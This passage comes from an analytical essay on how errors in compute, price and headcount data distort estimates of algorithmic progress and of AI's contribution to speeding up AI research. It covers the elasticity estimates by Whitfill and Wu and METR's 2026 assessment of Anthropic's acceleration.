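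The figures for Anthropic are weaker because the estimates for the two years use different kinds of evidence. For the end of 2024, the researchers divided a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year by $1.95 per H100-hour, which gives 209,000 H100 equivalents. A price of $1.50 would give 272,000, and a price of $2.50 would give 163,000. For the end of 2025, they relied mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and estimated 1.19 million H100 equivalents. The two estimates imply 5.7-fold growth, but combining the extreme ends of their 90 percent ranges would allow anything from 3-fold to 12-fold.

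Anthropic's reported cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025. Some of that gap could be real, for instance if most of the new capacity arrived late in the year or the company moved to cheaper chips, and some may come from the change of method.

Total capacity also includes the chips that serve customers. According to Epoch AI, research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024. If the share fell from 60 to 50 percent, research compute grew 3.8-fold while the total grew 4.5-fold. Using the total would then overstate the growth of research compute and credit too little progress to AI assistance.

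Financial reports can separate spending on compute for research and development from spending on compute for serving customers. Epoch AI uses press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on the first and $2.7 billion on the second in 2025. The second figure assumes a 40 percent gross margin on the company's projected revenue. Stock-market filings give firmer numbers for two Chinese developers. Compute for research and development made up 45 percent of Minimax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59 percent of Z.ai's in the first half of the year. Each of these figures covers only one period, so none of them gives a growth rate.

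*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A growing customer business could account for much of that increase, so growth in total compute spending is a poor substitute for growth in research compute.

Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its research compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company thinks the public should be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the first figures, for 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research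 took about 12 percent.

A single week can't show a trend, but the 12 percent shows how much depends on classification. If AI-driven research used almost no compute a year earlier and total research compute has since grown 4-fold, compute for other research has grown about 3.5-fold. An analyst who counts the whole 4-fold increase as growth in research compute treats part of the AI assistance as ordinary input growth, and so gets a lower AI speed-up factor.

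Errors in research compute matter less than errors in training compute, because research compute has a weight below one. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With that weight, the 1.4-fold disagreement over OpenAI's compute growth changes the expected pace of research by a factor of only 1.16. The weight is an assumption, and a larger one would increase the effect of the error.

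### Turning dollars into compute

An analyst who knows only what a laboratory spends needs a price index to convert that spending into compute. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, shows how much this conversion matters. Korinek and McKelvey used the electricity consumption of AI data centres in the United States to work out how many hours each type of chip had run. They then multiplied the hours by rental prices to get total spending, and by chip speed to get total capacity.

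Spending grew by 145 percent in 2024 and 142 percent in 2025, while capacity grew by 212 and 214 percent, so the price of a unit of compute fell by more than a fifth each year.

If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, dividing by the growth of spending gives a residual of 4.9-fold, and dividing by the growth of capacity gives 3.8-fold. The spending and capacity series cover all AI computing in the country, so neither residual is a real estimate of algorithmic progress. The two residuals differ because the price of compute fell, and an analyst working in dollars would mistake that fall for better algorithms.

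The same choice has a smaller effect on the second layer. Suppose the pace of research doubles with no growth in staff, and research compute has Greenblatt's weight of 0.45. The AI speed-up factor is then 1.34 if the analyst uses spending and 1.20 if they use capacity.

Actual bills may diverge from capacity even more. Korinek and McKelvey kept the rental price of each type of chip constant, so in their figures compute gets cheaper only when newer chips replace older ones. But Epoch AI reports that the rental price of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. A laboratory with short contracts would also have gained from that fall, while one with long contracts might have gained nothing for years.

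Their check against global chip sales raises a different difficulty. By that method, spending grew 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, a sharp slowdown, while the American figures show the growth rate holding steady. Global and American figures should differ, but here the trends differ too. Anyone using the global series to explain an acceleration in AI progress between those two years would have to explain why it happened while input growth slowed, a problem that doesn't arise with the American series.

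Capacity is also an imperfect measure of research compute. Korinek and McKelvey note that counting operations understates how much chips have improved, because newer chips also have more memory and faster connections. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Laboratories that spend more of their compute on agents and reinforcement learning benefit more from memory, so an index based on 8-bit speed probably understates the growth of their research compute.

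A suitable index would track the price of a fixed set of research tasks, such as a small pretraining run, a round of reinforcement learning and a day's work by a coding agent. Without one, analysts have to use indices built for other purposes, some of which would remove the algorithmic progress they want to measure. Korinek and McKelvey, for example, adjust training output for algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year, a figure from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That makes sense for measuring output, but if an analyst used the adjusted series as the compute input, the input would grow 9.4-fold a year and the residual would shrink from 3.8-fold to 1.3-fold, only because the input already included most of the algorithmic progress.

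Comparisons of training cost can also overstate algorithmic progress, because part of the fall in cost comes from hardware. Byrnes cites nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. By his rough estimate, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 and better use of the hardware for another factor of 2.5. Removing both leaves a 40-fold gain from algorithms and data, or 1.7-fold a year.

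In the table, errors in training compute affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and errors in research compute affect the AI speed-up factor.

| Error | Recorded growth of the input | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for closed models are too high by a constant factor | Correct | Algorithmic progress correct |
| The overestimate for closed models grows | Too high | Algorithmic progress too low |
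| Utilisation rises but the analyst assumes a fixed rate | Too low | Algorithmic progress too high |
| Utilisation falls but the analyst assumes a fixed rate | Too high | Algorithmic progress too low |
| Engineers keep utilisation constant and the company also reports this as an efficiency gain | Correct | Correct by subtraction; too high if the analyst uses the company's figure |
| The analyst misses a move to lower-precision training | Too low | Algorithmic progress too high |
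| The analyst wrongly assumes low precision as new chips widen the speed gap | Too high | Algorithmic progress too low |
| The analyst leaves out a growing share of reinforcement learning | Too low | Algorithmic progress too high |
| The analyst counts growing reinforcement learning at pretraining utilisation | Too high | Algorithmic progress too low |
| The analyst leaves out teacher models as developers rely on them more | Too low | Algorithmic progress too high |
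| Developers start to extend old models and the analyst counts only the new training | Too low | Algorithmic progress too high |
| Cluster time includes a growing share of failed runs | Too high | Algorithmic progress too low |
| The analyst uses total compute while research's share of it falls | Too high | AI speed-up too low |
| The analyst uses spending while compute gets cheaper | Too low | AI speed-up too high |
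| The analyst measures chips by 8-bit speed while research comes to depend more on memory | Too low | AI speed-up too high |

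## Errors in headcount and research effort

Nobody can count research effort from records the way a laboratory can count the operations in a training run, so analysts usually rely on headcount, which includes sales staff and leaves out contractors. Errors in headcount affect only the second layer of the accounting, and therefore the estimate of AI's contribution.

### The research production equation

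The second layer rests on an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

log(rate of algorithmic progress) = a_L log L + a_K log K − φ log A + log S

L is human research effort, K is research compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and S is the AI speed-up factor. The weight a_L is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by 1 percent, and a_K is the same for research compute. φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The equation omits a constant that depends on the units, because it cancels when an analyst compares two years.

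S is the residual here, so input errors pass into it with their signs reversed, but the weights shrink them:

yearly error in log S = −(a_L × drift in L) − (a_K × drift in K)

If the records understate the growth of either input, its drift is negative and S comes out too high. Suppose a_L is 0.5 and true research effort doubles every year, while recorded headcount grows only 1.5-fold. After two years, true effort has grown 4-fold and recorded headcount 2.25-fold. The ratio between them is 1.78, and its square root is 1.33, so the analyst credits AI with a 1.33-fold speed-up that came from people.

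The weight on labour is uncertain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) take the weights from spending shares, as Solow did with income shares. They guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending at leading laboratories, which leaves about a third for labour. With a labour weight of one third, the false speed-up in the example falls to 1.21-fold, compared with 1.37-fold under Greenblatt's weight of 0.55.

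The two weights don't have to add up to 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If the true weights add up to 0.8 but the analyst assumes 1, and both inputs grow 3-fold a year, the analyst will overestimate the inputs' contribution and underestimate S by 20 percent after a year.

### When ideas become harder to find

Researchers can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that the field has already used up. Later gains take more effort, and the parameter φ represents this.

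Leaving φ out makes S too low, and the error can be large. If φ is 1 and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, laboratories need three times as much effort each year to maintain the same pace. An analyst who ignores φ expects three times the effort to triple the pace. When the pace stays the same, the analyst estimates S at one third, as if AI had made research three times slower.

Nobody can observe φ directly. Analysts infer it from a period before AI assistance mattered, when S was 1. If algorithms improved at a steady rate in that period, the growing difficulty of finding ideas must have exactly offset the growth of the inputs:

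φ × g_A = (a_L × yearly growth of log L) + (a_K × yearly growth of log K)

Under this calibration, if the records already understated headcount growth by the same amount in the earlier period, φ is also too low, and the two errors cancel as long as algorithms keep improving at the old rate. The false 1.33-fold speed-up therefore appears only if the undercount is new or the analyst takes φ from another source.

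If algorithmic progress accelerates, the error in φ becomes the larger of the two. If progress in the same example rises from 3-fold to 6-fold a year, and headcount growth is understated throughout, the estimate of S is 9 percent too low after one year at the faster pace. A long-standing undercount of researchers can therefore make AI's contribution look smaller than it is, while a recent undercount makes it look larger.

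φ also depends on how the analyst measured the inputs. When Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers on language processing as the input, they estimated a return to research of 1.89. That corresponds to a φ of 0.53 if the weights add up to 1. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI, whose staff grew 2.3-fold a year and whose compute spending grew 3.7-fold. With 3-fold algorithmic progress, those figures give a return just under 1 and a φ of about 1.05. Anyone who combined the φ from paper counts with OpenAI's staff and compute figures would make S too low by a factor of almost 1.8 each year.

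### Who counts as a researcher

Published estimates of headcount growth vary by company and by definition. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives yearly growth of 2-fold at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. Tadepalli uses about 2.4-fold a year for the leading laboratories, but also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grew by 23 percent a year. With a_L at 0.5, the choice between Tadepalli's two figures changes S by a factor of 1.4 in a year.

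Most public headcount figures cover all employees. Cunningham and colleagues warn that total headcount may not track the number of researchers, and recent job advertisements suggest the two are diverging. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

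Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so these percentages don't measure the make-up of existing staff. But if researchers' share of staff is falling, total headcount overstates the growth of research effort and S comes out too low. Suppose total staff grow 2.4-fold while researchers fall from 50 to 40 percent of them. The number of researchers then grows 1.9-fold, and using total headcount instead makes S 11 percent too low.

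Counts of research staff depend on who qualifies as a researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts anyone in the company's research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* database counts everyone at OpenAI, including support staff, but only the main AI division at Google, so it omits some Google staff who do the same support work. These differences matter little for growth rates as long as they stay constant, but a reorganisation can change them suddenly. For example, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups. A series that counted only DeepMind before the merger and the combined group afterwards would show a jump in headcount even if Google had hired no one.

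In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) use computing power and labour to explain about fifty years of AI papers, patents and benchmark results. They measure labour by counting the people in the United States whom census data list as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. They give labour a weight of 0.8 and computing power 0.2, because payroll makes up about 80 percent of value added in the American research and development industry. AI laboratories spend a far larger share of their money on compute, so a labour weight of 0.8 is probably too high for them.

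Most computer scientists don't work on AI. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge this and rightly note that the overcount does no harm if AI's share of the occupation is constant, but their evidence on compute makes a constant share doubtful. Sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If AI's share of computer scientists also rose sixfold over those twelve years, the census series would understate the growth of AI research effort by a factor of 1.16 a year. With a weight of 0.8, this would create false productivity growth of 13 percent a year.

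In recent years, benchmark results have improved faster than the model predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that this is because their series understates the growth of AI compute. Undercounting AI researchers would produce the same pattern, and in their equation an error in labour has four times the effect of an equal error in compute.

Outdated headcounts also cause error. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* notes that private companies don't have to publish staff numbers, and Epoch AI has found more recent figures for revenue than for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. At a company growing 2.4-fold a year, a count that is three months out of date is 20 percent too low. METR has used internal headcount data, but most analysts have to rely on press reports.

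### Effort that headcount doesn't show

Epoch AI's database is meant to count full-time permanent staff. It leaves out part-time data contractors and treats data vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor as separate companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation*. If a laboratory's use of outside labour grows faster than its staff, headcount understates the growth of effort and S is overestimated. The gap differs between companies. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open roles for human data work at xAI, which seems to keep this work in-house, and no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. A company that moved its data work to a vendor would appear to shrink even if the same people kept doing the same tasks.

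However, adding contractors to L is wrong if the analyst has already subtracted purchased data in the first layer. The gains from that data are then no longer part of algorithmic progress, so counting the people who produced it as research effort would subtract their work a second time and make S too low.

A rise in working hours also makes S too high if the analyst counts only people. If researchers go from 50 to 60 hours a week and each hour stays as productive, effort rises by 20 percent and S is 10 percent too high. This error can't continue for long, because people can't keep adding hours every year. Good data on hours are scarce. Even OpenAI converted the figures to a standard eight-hour workday when it compared the running time of its AI agents with human labour.

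Differences in skill can bias S in either direction. Suppose a laboratory has 100 senior researchers and 100 juniors who each contribute half as much as a senior. If it hires another 200 juniors, headcount doubles but effort grows only 1.67-fold, so using headcount makes S 9 percent too low. If the laboratory instead hires mostly people who are more skilled than its current staff, headcount understates the growth of effort and makes S too high.

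Jorgenson and Griliches adjusted for skill by weighting workers by their pay. In AI, pay may track skill less closely, because laboratories competing for the same few people can drive up salaries without making anyone more productive. Douglas and Verstyuk leave skill out of their series, reasoning that pay in the occupation has kept a stable premium over average pay since 1970. A stable premium supports a constant adjustment for the occupation as a whole, but not for a handful of laboratories whose hiring may have changed. Tadepalli objects more basically to adding up people, even with weights, because doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

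Staff also move between projects. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers throughout the year but raises the number working on its next leading model from 300 to 600, effort on that model doubles. An analyst who measures progress by that model and effort by total headcount gets an S that is 1.41 times too high. Moving people from that model to other projects makes S too low.

OpenAI has published an example of such a shift in compute, though not in staff. In August 2026 it restricted the use of its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so the total hardly changed.

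A laboratory's headcount also leaves out people elsewhere whose ideas contribute to its progress. For example, the residual connections in language models owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that research staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, a laboratory's headcount overstates the growth of the total effort behind its algorithms, and S comes out too low. Suppose half of that effort is inside the laboratory at the start of a year and grows 2.4-fold over the year, while the outside half grows 1.23-fold. Total effort then grows 1.8-fold, and using only the inside half makes S 13 percent too low.

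The correction could be smaller, because methods developed outside a laboratory may not work at the scale of the leading models. It could also change direction. If competitors suddenly publish more useful research, the laboratory will improve faster with no change in its staff, and the analyst may attribute this to the laboratory's AI tools.

New employees take time to produce results. When headcount grows at a constant rate, a constant delay has no effect on S, because effective effort grows at the same rate as headcount. When hiring speeds up, the delay first lowers S and then raises it. Suppose headcount usually grows 1.5-fold a year but grows 2.5-fold in 2025, and new staff contribute nothing for a year. In 2025 the analyst counts people who are not yet contributing, so S is 23 percent too low. In 2026 those people start contributing while hiring returns to normal, so the analyst finds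 a false 1.29-fold speed-up. The errors cancel over the two years, but an analyst who looked only at 2026 would see an apparent jump in AI's contribution.

### Counting AI assistants as research compute

Laboratories run their AI assistants on some of the same chips they use for experiments. An analyst who enters all of this compute under K subtracts the contribution S should capture.

Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of compute for experiments, and a_K is 0.5. It adds another 100 units to run AI agents, and research becomes 1.41 times as fast. If K is experiment compute, it stays at 100 and S is 1.41. If K is total research compute, it doubles to 200. Under the equation, that doubling alone accounts for a 1.41-fold speed-up, so S is 1 even though the agents produced the whole speed-up.

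The size of this error depends on how much research compute the assistants use. OpenAI reported that the share going to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the level. The share must have started at 1 percent or less. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, including it would overstate the growth of experiment compute by a factor of 1.11 and make S 5 percent too low. If it rose from 0.5 to 50 percent, S would be 29 percent too low. At Anthropic, where the share is about 12 percent, the error would be at most about 6 percent.

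Counting agents as extra staff has the same effect on the labour side. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Adding the agent time to L would make research effort 4.1 times the human total. With a_L at 0.5, labour would then account for a 2-fold speed-up, which might leave little or nothing for S.

The ratio of 3.1 also does not measure S. An agent's workday measures running time, and many agents can run at once on work of little value. When OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention.

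Spending data can hide the same double counting. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices the company charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. An analyst who measured research effort by total spending per researcher would count this as ordinary input growth, even though it pays for AI assistance.

If K excludes the agents' compute, S measures how much faster research goes when people and experiments stay the same. But a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to take the agents' compute from its experiments. If it moves half of its chips from experiments to agents and research continues at the same pace, S is 1.41 with experiment compute held fixed, even though the laboratory's overall gain is zero. A forecast of what AI could do without more chips needs this overall gain. Either calculation is sound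 if the analyst states which compute stays fixed and uses the same definition in both years.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

The research production equation also assumes that the weights stay the same however much compute each researcher has. Whether they do depends on how easily compute can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage rise in the ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute.

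The faster-growing input gains weight if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the slower-growing input becomes a bottleneck and gains weight. Since research compute has grown faster than staff, a low σ would make headcount errors more important over time. It would also mean that a large supply of AI researchers could achieve little without more compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then:

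log(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu took headcount from PitchBook, a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff, and assumed that researchers were a constant share of the total. If that share actually fell while compute became cheaper relative to wages, compute per researcher rose faster than their figures show, and their estimate of σ is too low.

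The wage data came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute was based on rental rates, adjusted for the speed of the chips that each company probably used.

The data on research compute were the weakest. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year. The estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 implies a very different ratio. The error would affect σ if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if the error was constant.

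The regression included firm fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between companies but can also amplify noise. It gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and researchers appeared to be close substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. In this version, the input is the number of experiments at the scale of the leading models, which is research compute divided by training compute. The equation gains a term:

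log(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × log(training compute)

The estimate of σ was now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, suggesting that researchers and experiments are complements that laboratories need in fixed proportions.

The choice of unit can reverse the conclusion, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose wages stay the same and the price of an operation falls to a tenth, while research and training compute both grow 1,000-fold and staff grow 10-fold. Labour becomes 10 times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per researcher rises 100-fold. The elasticity of substitution (σ) is therefore 2, because 100 is 10 squared.

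Measuring compute in frontier-scale experiments gives a different estimate from the same history. Each experiment needs 1,000 times as much compute as before at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. The laboratory can run the same number of experiments as before but has 10 times the staff, so experiments per researcher have fallen to a tenth. Since this 10-fold fall accompanied a 100-fold rise in the cost of experiments relative to labour, σ is 0.5.

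A negative σ would mean that laboratories use relatively more of an input when its relative price rises, which a cost-minimising company would not do and the model does not allow. The estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so chance could explain the sign. But the way Whitfill and Wu built the data may be a more serious problem. They set research compute at a third of training compute, so holding training compute fixed in the regression also fixes research compute, and only headcount can vary in the ratio K ÷ L. The estimate therefore shows only that companies had about 0.1 percent more staff when labour was 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. Competition for researchers could produce that pattern by raising hiring and wages together, in which case the pattern would not be evidence about experiments.

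Whitfill and Wu recognise that their assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant and that this could badly distort the second estimate. They also repeated both regressions with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ with compute counted directly | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---:|---:|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
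| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using only wage differences that local pay predicts | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a different calculation of compute prices moved the first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Values above 1 indicate substitutes and values below 1 indicate complements, so changing one input series reversed the finding. They also point out that if the direct count of compute were the right one, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which is a fair description of both versions.

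The choice of unit affects S even if σ is 1. Suppose research compute and training compute both grow 4-fold a year, and a_K is 0.5. Research compute counted directly should double the pace of progress each year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, but the number of frontier-scale experiments it can support does not grow at all. With the same φ, the values of S based on these two measures would differ by a factor of 2 every year, more than any of the headcount errors in the examples above.

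Calibrating φ separately for each unit removes this difference while progress is steady, because the increase in compute needed per experiment then appears either as slower growth in K or as a higher φ. Counting it in both places would make S too high. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began tracking them in January 2025. It also reports that its available compute had grown significantly, but it doesn't give the size of the experiments, so the figure isn't enough to determine which unit is right.

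## Whether input errors could explain the acceleration credited to AI

Most errors in compute and headcount estimates arise because analysts work from outside the laboratories. In late 2026, however, METR worked inside Anthropic with access to its records. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Unrecorded growth in training compute is very unlikely to explain an acceleration of that size. Research compute and changes in training method are harder to rule out, especially if the true acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate.

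### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

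Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

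METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Overall, METR judged that growth had sped up by a factor of about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

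Compute errors can't affect these ratios, but the choice of models can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model and no other change in the trend. Adding internal models weakens that explanation and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

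Some of that increase could come from timing. A company has its internal models before the public does, so adding them only at the end of a series makes recent growth look faster. If the usual delay before release is two months, measuring from a public model to an internal one a year later captures fourteen months of progress. This overstates growth by a sixth, which is more than the change from 1.7 to 1.9. Treating both periods the same way would remove the problem.

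A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the points well. If so, part of the acceleration would be a one-time gain from moving to a larger model, which depends mostly on training compute.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

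### Could training compute explain it?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It had Anthropic's own compute figures, including separate ones for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it did not have to guess the number of chips or how fully the company used them. Outsiders can't check those figures, but they can work out how large an increase in compute would have been needed to explain the acceleration.

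Suppose that Anthropic's training compute used to grow 4-fold a year and its algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grew 12-fold. If capability then grows 1.9 times as fast, effective compute must grow by 12 to the power of 1.9, or 112-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency still grows 3-fold, training compute would have to grow 37-fold. The last two columns of the table show how much algorithmic progress must speed up if compute instead keeps its old pace.

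| Acceleration in capability | Growth of effective compute | Compute growth that would explain it alone | Algorithmic speed-up, if the old split was 4-fold compute and 3-fold algorithms | Algorithmic speed-up, if the old split was 2-fold compute and 6-fold algorithms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 15-fold | 5-fold | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 32-fold | 11-fold | 1.90 | 1.55 |
| 1.9 | 112-fold | 37-fold | 3.04 | 2.25 |
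| 2.8 | 1,050-fold | 350-fold | 5.07 | 3.50 |

The third column uses the split of 4-fold and 3-fold.

Growth of 37-fold in a year is far above any public estimate. Nesov's revised guesses were 7 × 10^25 FLOP for Opus 4 and 3 × 10^26 for a model of Mythos 5's class, an increase of about 4-fold. Growth of 37-fold from Opus 4 would give a model of 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

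Even large errors in the records would not be enough to explain the acceleration credited to AI. Suppose an outsider recorded 4-fold growth in compute over a year but missed that, in the same year, pretraining's share of compute fell from 95 to 50 percent and chip utilisation doubled. True compute would have grown about 15-fold, which would explain an acceleration of 1.5 but not 1.9. METR had internal records, so it was unlikely to make either mistake.

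The case against training compute as the explanation is weaker at the low end of METR's range. An acceleration of 1.1 would require compute to grow only about 5-fold, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for leading models generally. At 1.4, compute would have to grow 11-fold, which is unlikely but not absurd. The case therefore depends on the capability measurements as well as the compute records.

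Measurement errors also affect estimates of how much algorithmic progress sped up. An overall acceleration of 1.9 means that algorithms improved 3.0 times as fast as before if compute had been growing 4-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, but only 2.25 times as fast if compute had been growing 2-fold and algorithms 6-fold. The extra growth is 9.4-fold a year in both cases, and only the starting rate of algorithmic progress differs. An analyst who overestimated how fast Anthropic's compute grew before October 2025 would therefore exaggerate AI's effect, even with perfect data for the following year.

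### Could people and research compute explain it?

If AI did not speed up algorithmic progress, faster growth in human effort and research compute must have. The table shows how fast these inputs would have had to grow to produce the speed-up immediately, if staff normally grow 2.4-fold a year and research compute 4-fold. It uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and leaves aside for now that ideas get harder to find.

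| Input that grows faster than usual | To speed up algorithms 3.0-fold | To speed up algorithms 2.25-fold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff only | 18-fold | 10-fold |
| Research compute only | 47-fold | 24-fold |
| Both, in the same proportion | 7-fold and 12-fold | 5-fold and 9-fold |

Hiring on that scale would be hard to miss in any headcount, and Cotra assumes the human workforce has kept growing at about its old rate. Research compute is more uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates imply Anthropic's total computing capacity grew 5.7-fold during 2025, with extremes of about 3-fold and 12-fold. If research compute grew 5.7-fold instead of the usual 4-fold, research would be 1.17 times as fast, which is about 14 percent of a 3.0-fold speed-up in log terms. With 12-fold growth, research would be 1.64 times as fast, or 44 percent of the speed-up. If algorithms sped up only 2.25-fold, 12-fold compute growth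 would account for 61 percent.

These figures mostly cover the months before the acceleration that METR measured, and they include chips that serve customers. But they show that research compute could plausibly account for a large minority of the speed-up, or even a small majority, without any growth in training compute.

Tadepalli objects to METR's figure of 80 percent. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy more research compute to test their extra ideas. He calculates that accounting for this added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Suppose AI makes labour 4 times as productive and Anthropic responds by raising research compute to 4 times its usual trend. Research then becomes 4 times as fast, with a factor of 2.1 from labour and 1.9 from compute.

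His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, not on a record of what it did. It also leaves open how to classify compute that the company bought because AI had made compute more useful. Hulten faced the same choice with investment that follows from new technology. Tadepalli's division suits a regulator deciding whether to limit research compute, because the gain would be smaller without the extra chips. Someone who wants to know what caused the whole chain of events could reasonably credit AI with both parts of the gain.

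S, the AI speed-up factor, depends heavily on AI's share. With an overall acceleration of 1.9 and an AI share of 80 percent, S is 2.6 if the split is 4-fold and 3-fold, and 2.0 if it is 2-fold and 6-fold. With an AI share of 50 percent, S falls to 2.0 and 1.6 respectively. With that share and an acceleration of only 1.4, S is between 1.3 and 1.5.

Every explanation for the acceleration, including AI, must also account for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner. After a year in which algorithms improve 28-fold instead of 3-fold, they are more than 9 times further ahead than they would have been. If the same staff and compute figures represent the steady period before AI assistance, φ is about 1, and by the end of the year people, compute and AI together would have to supply about 28 times as much research input as the old trend. With the split of 2-fold and 6-fold, φ is about 0.6,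 and they would have to supply 9 times as much.

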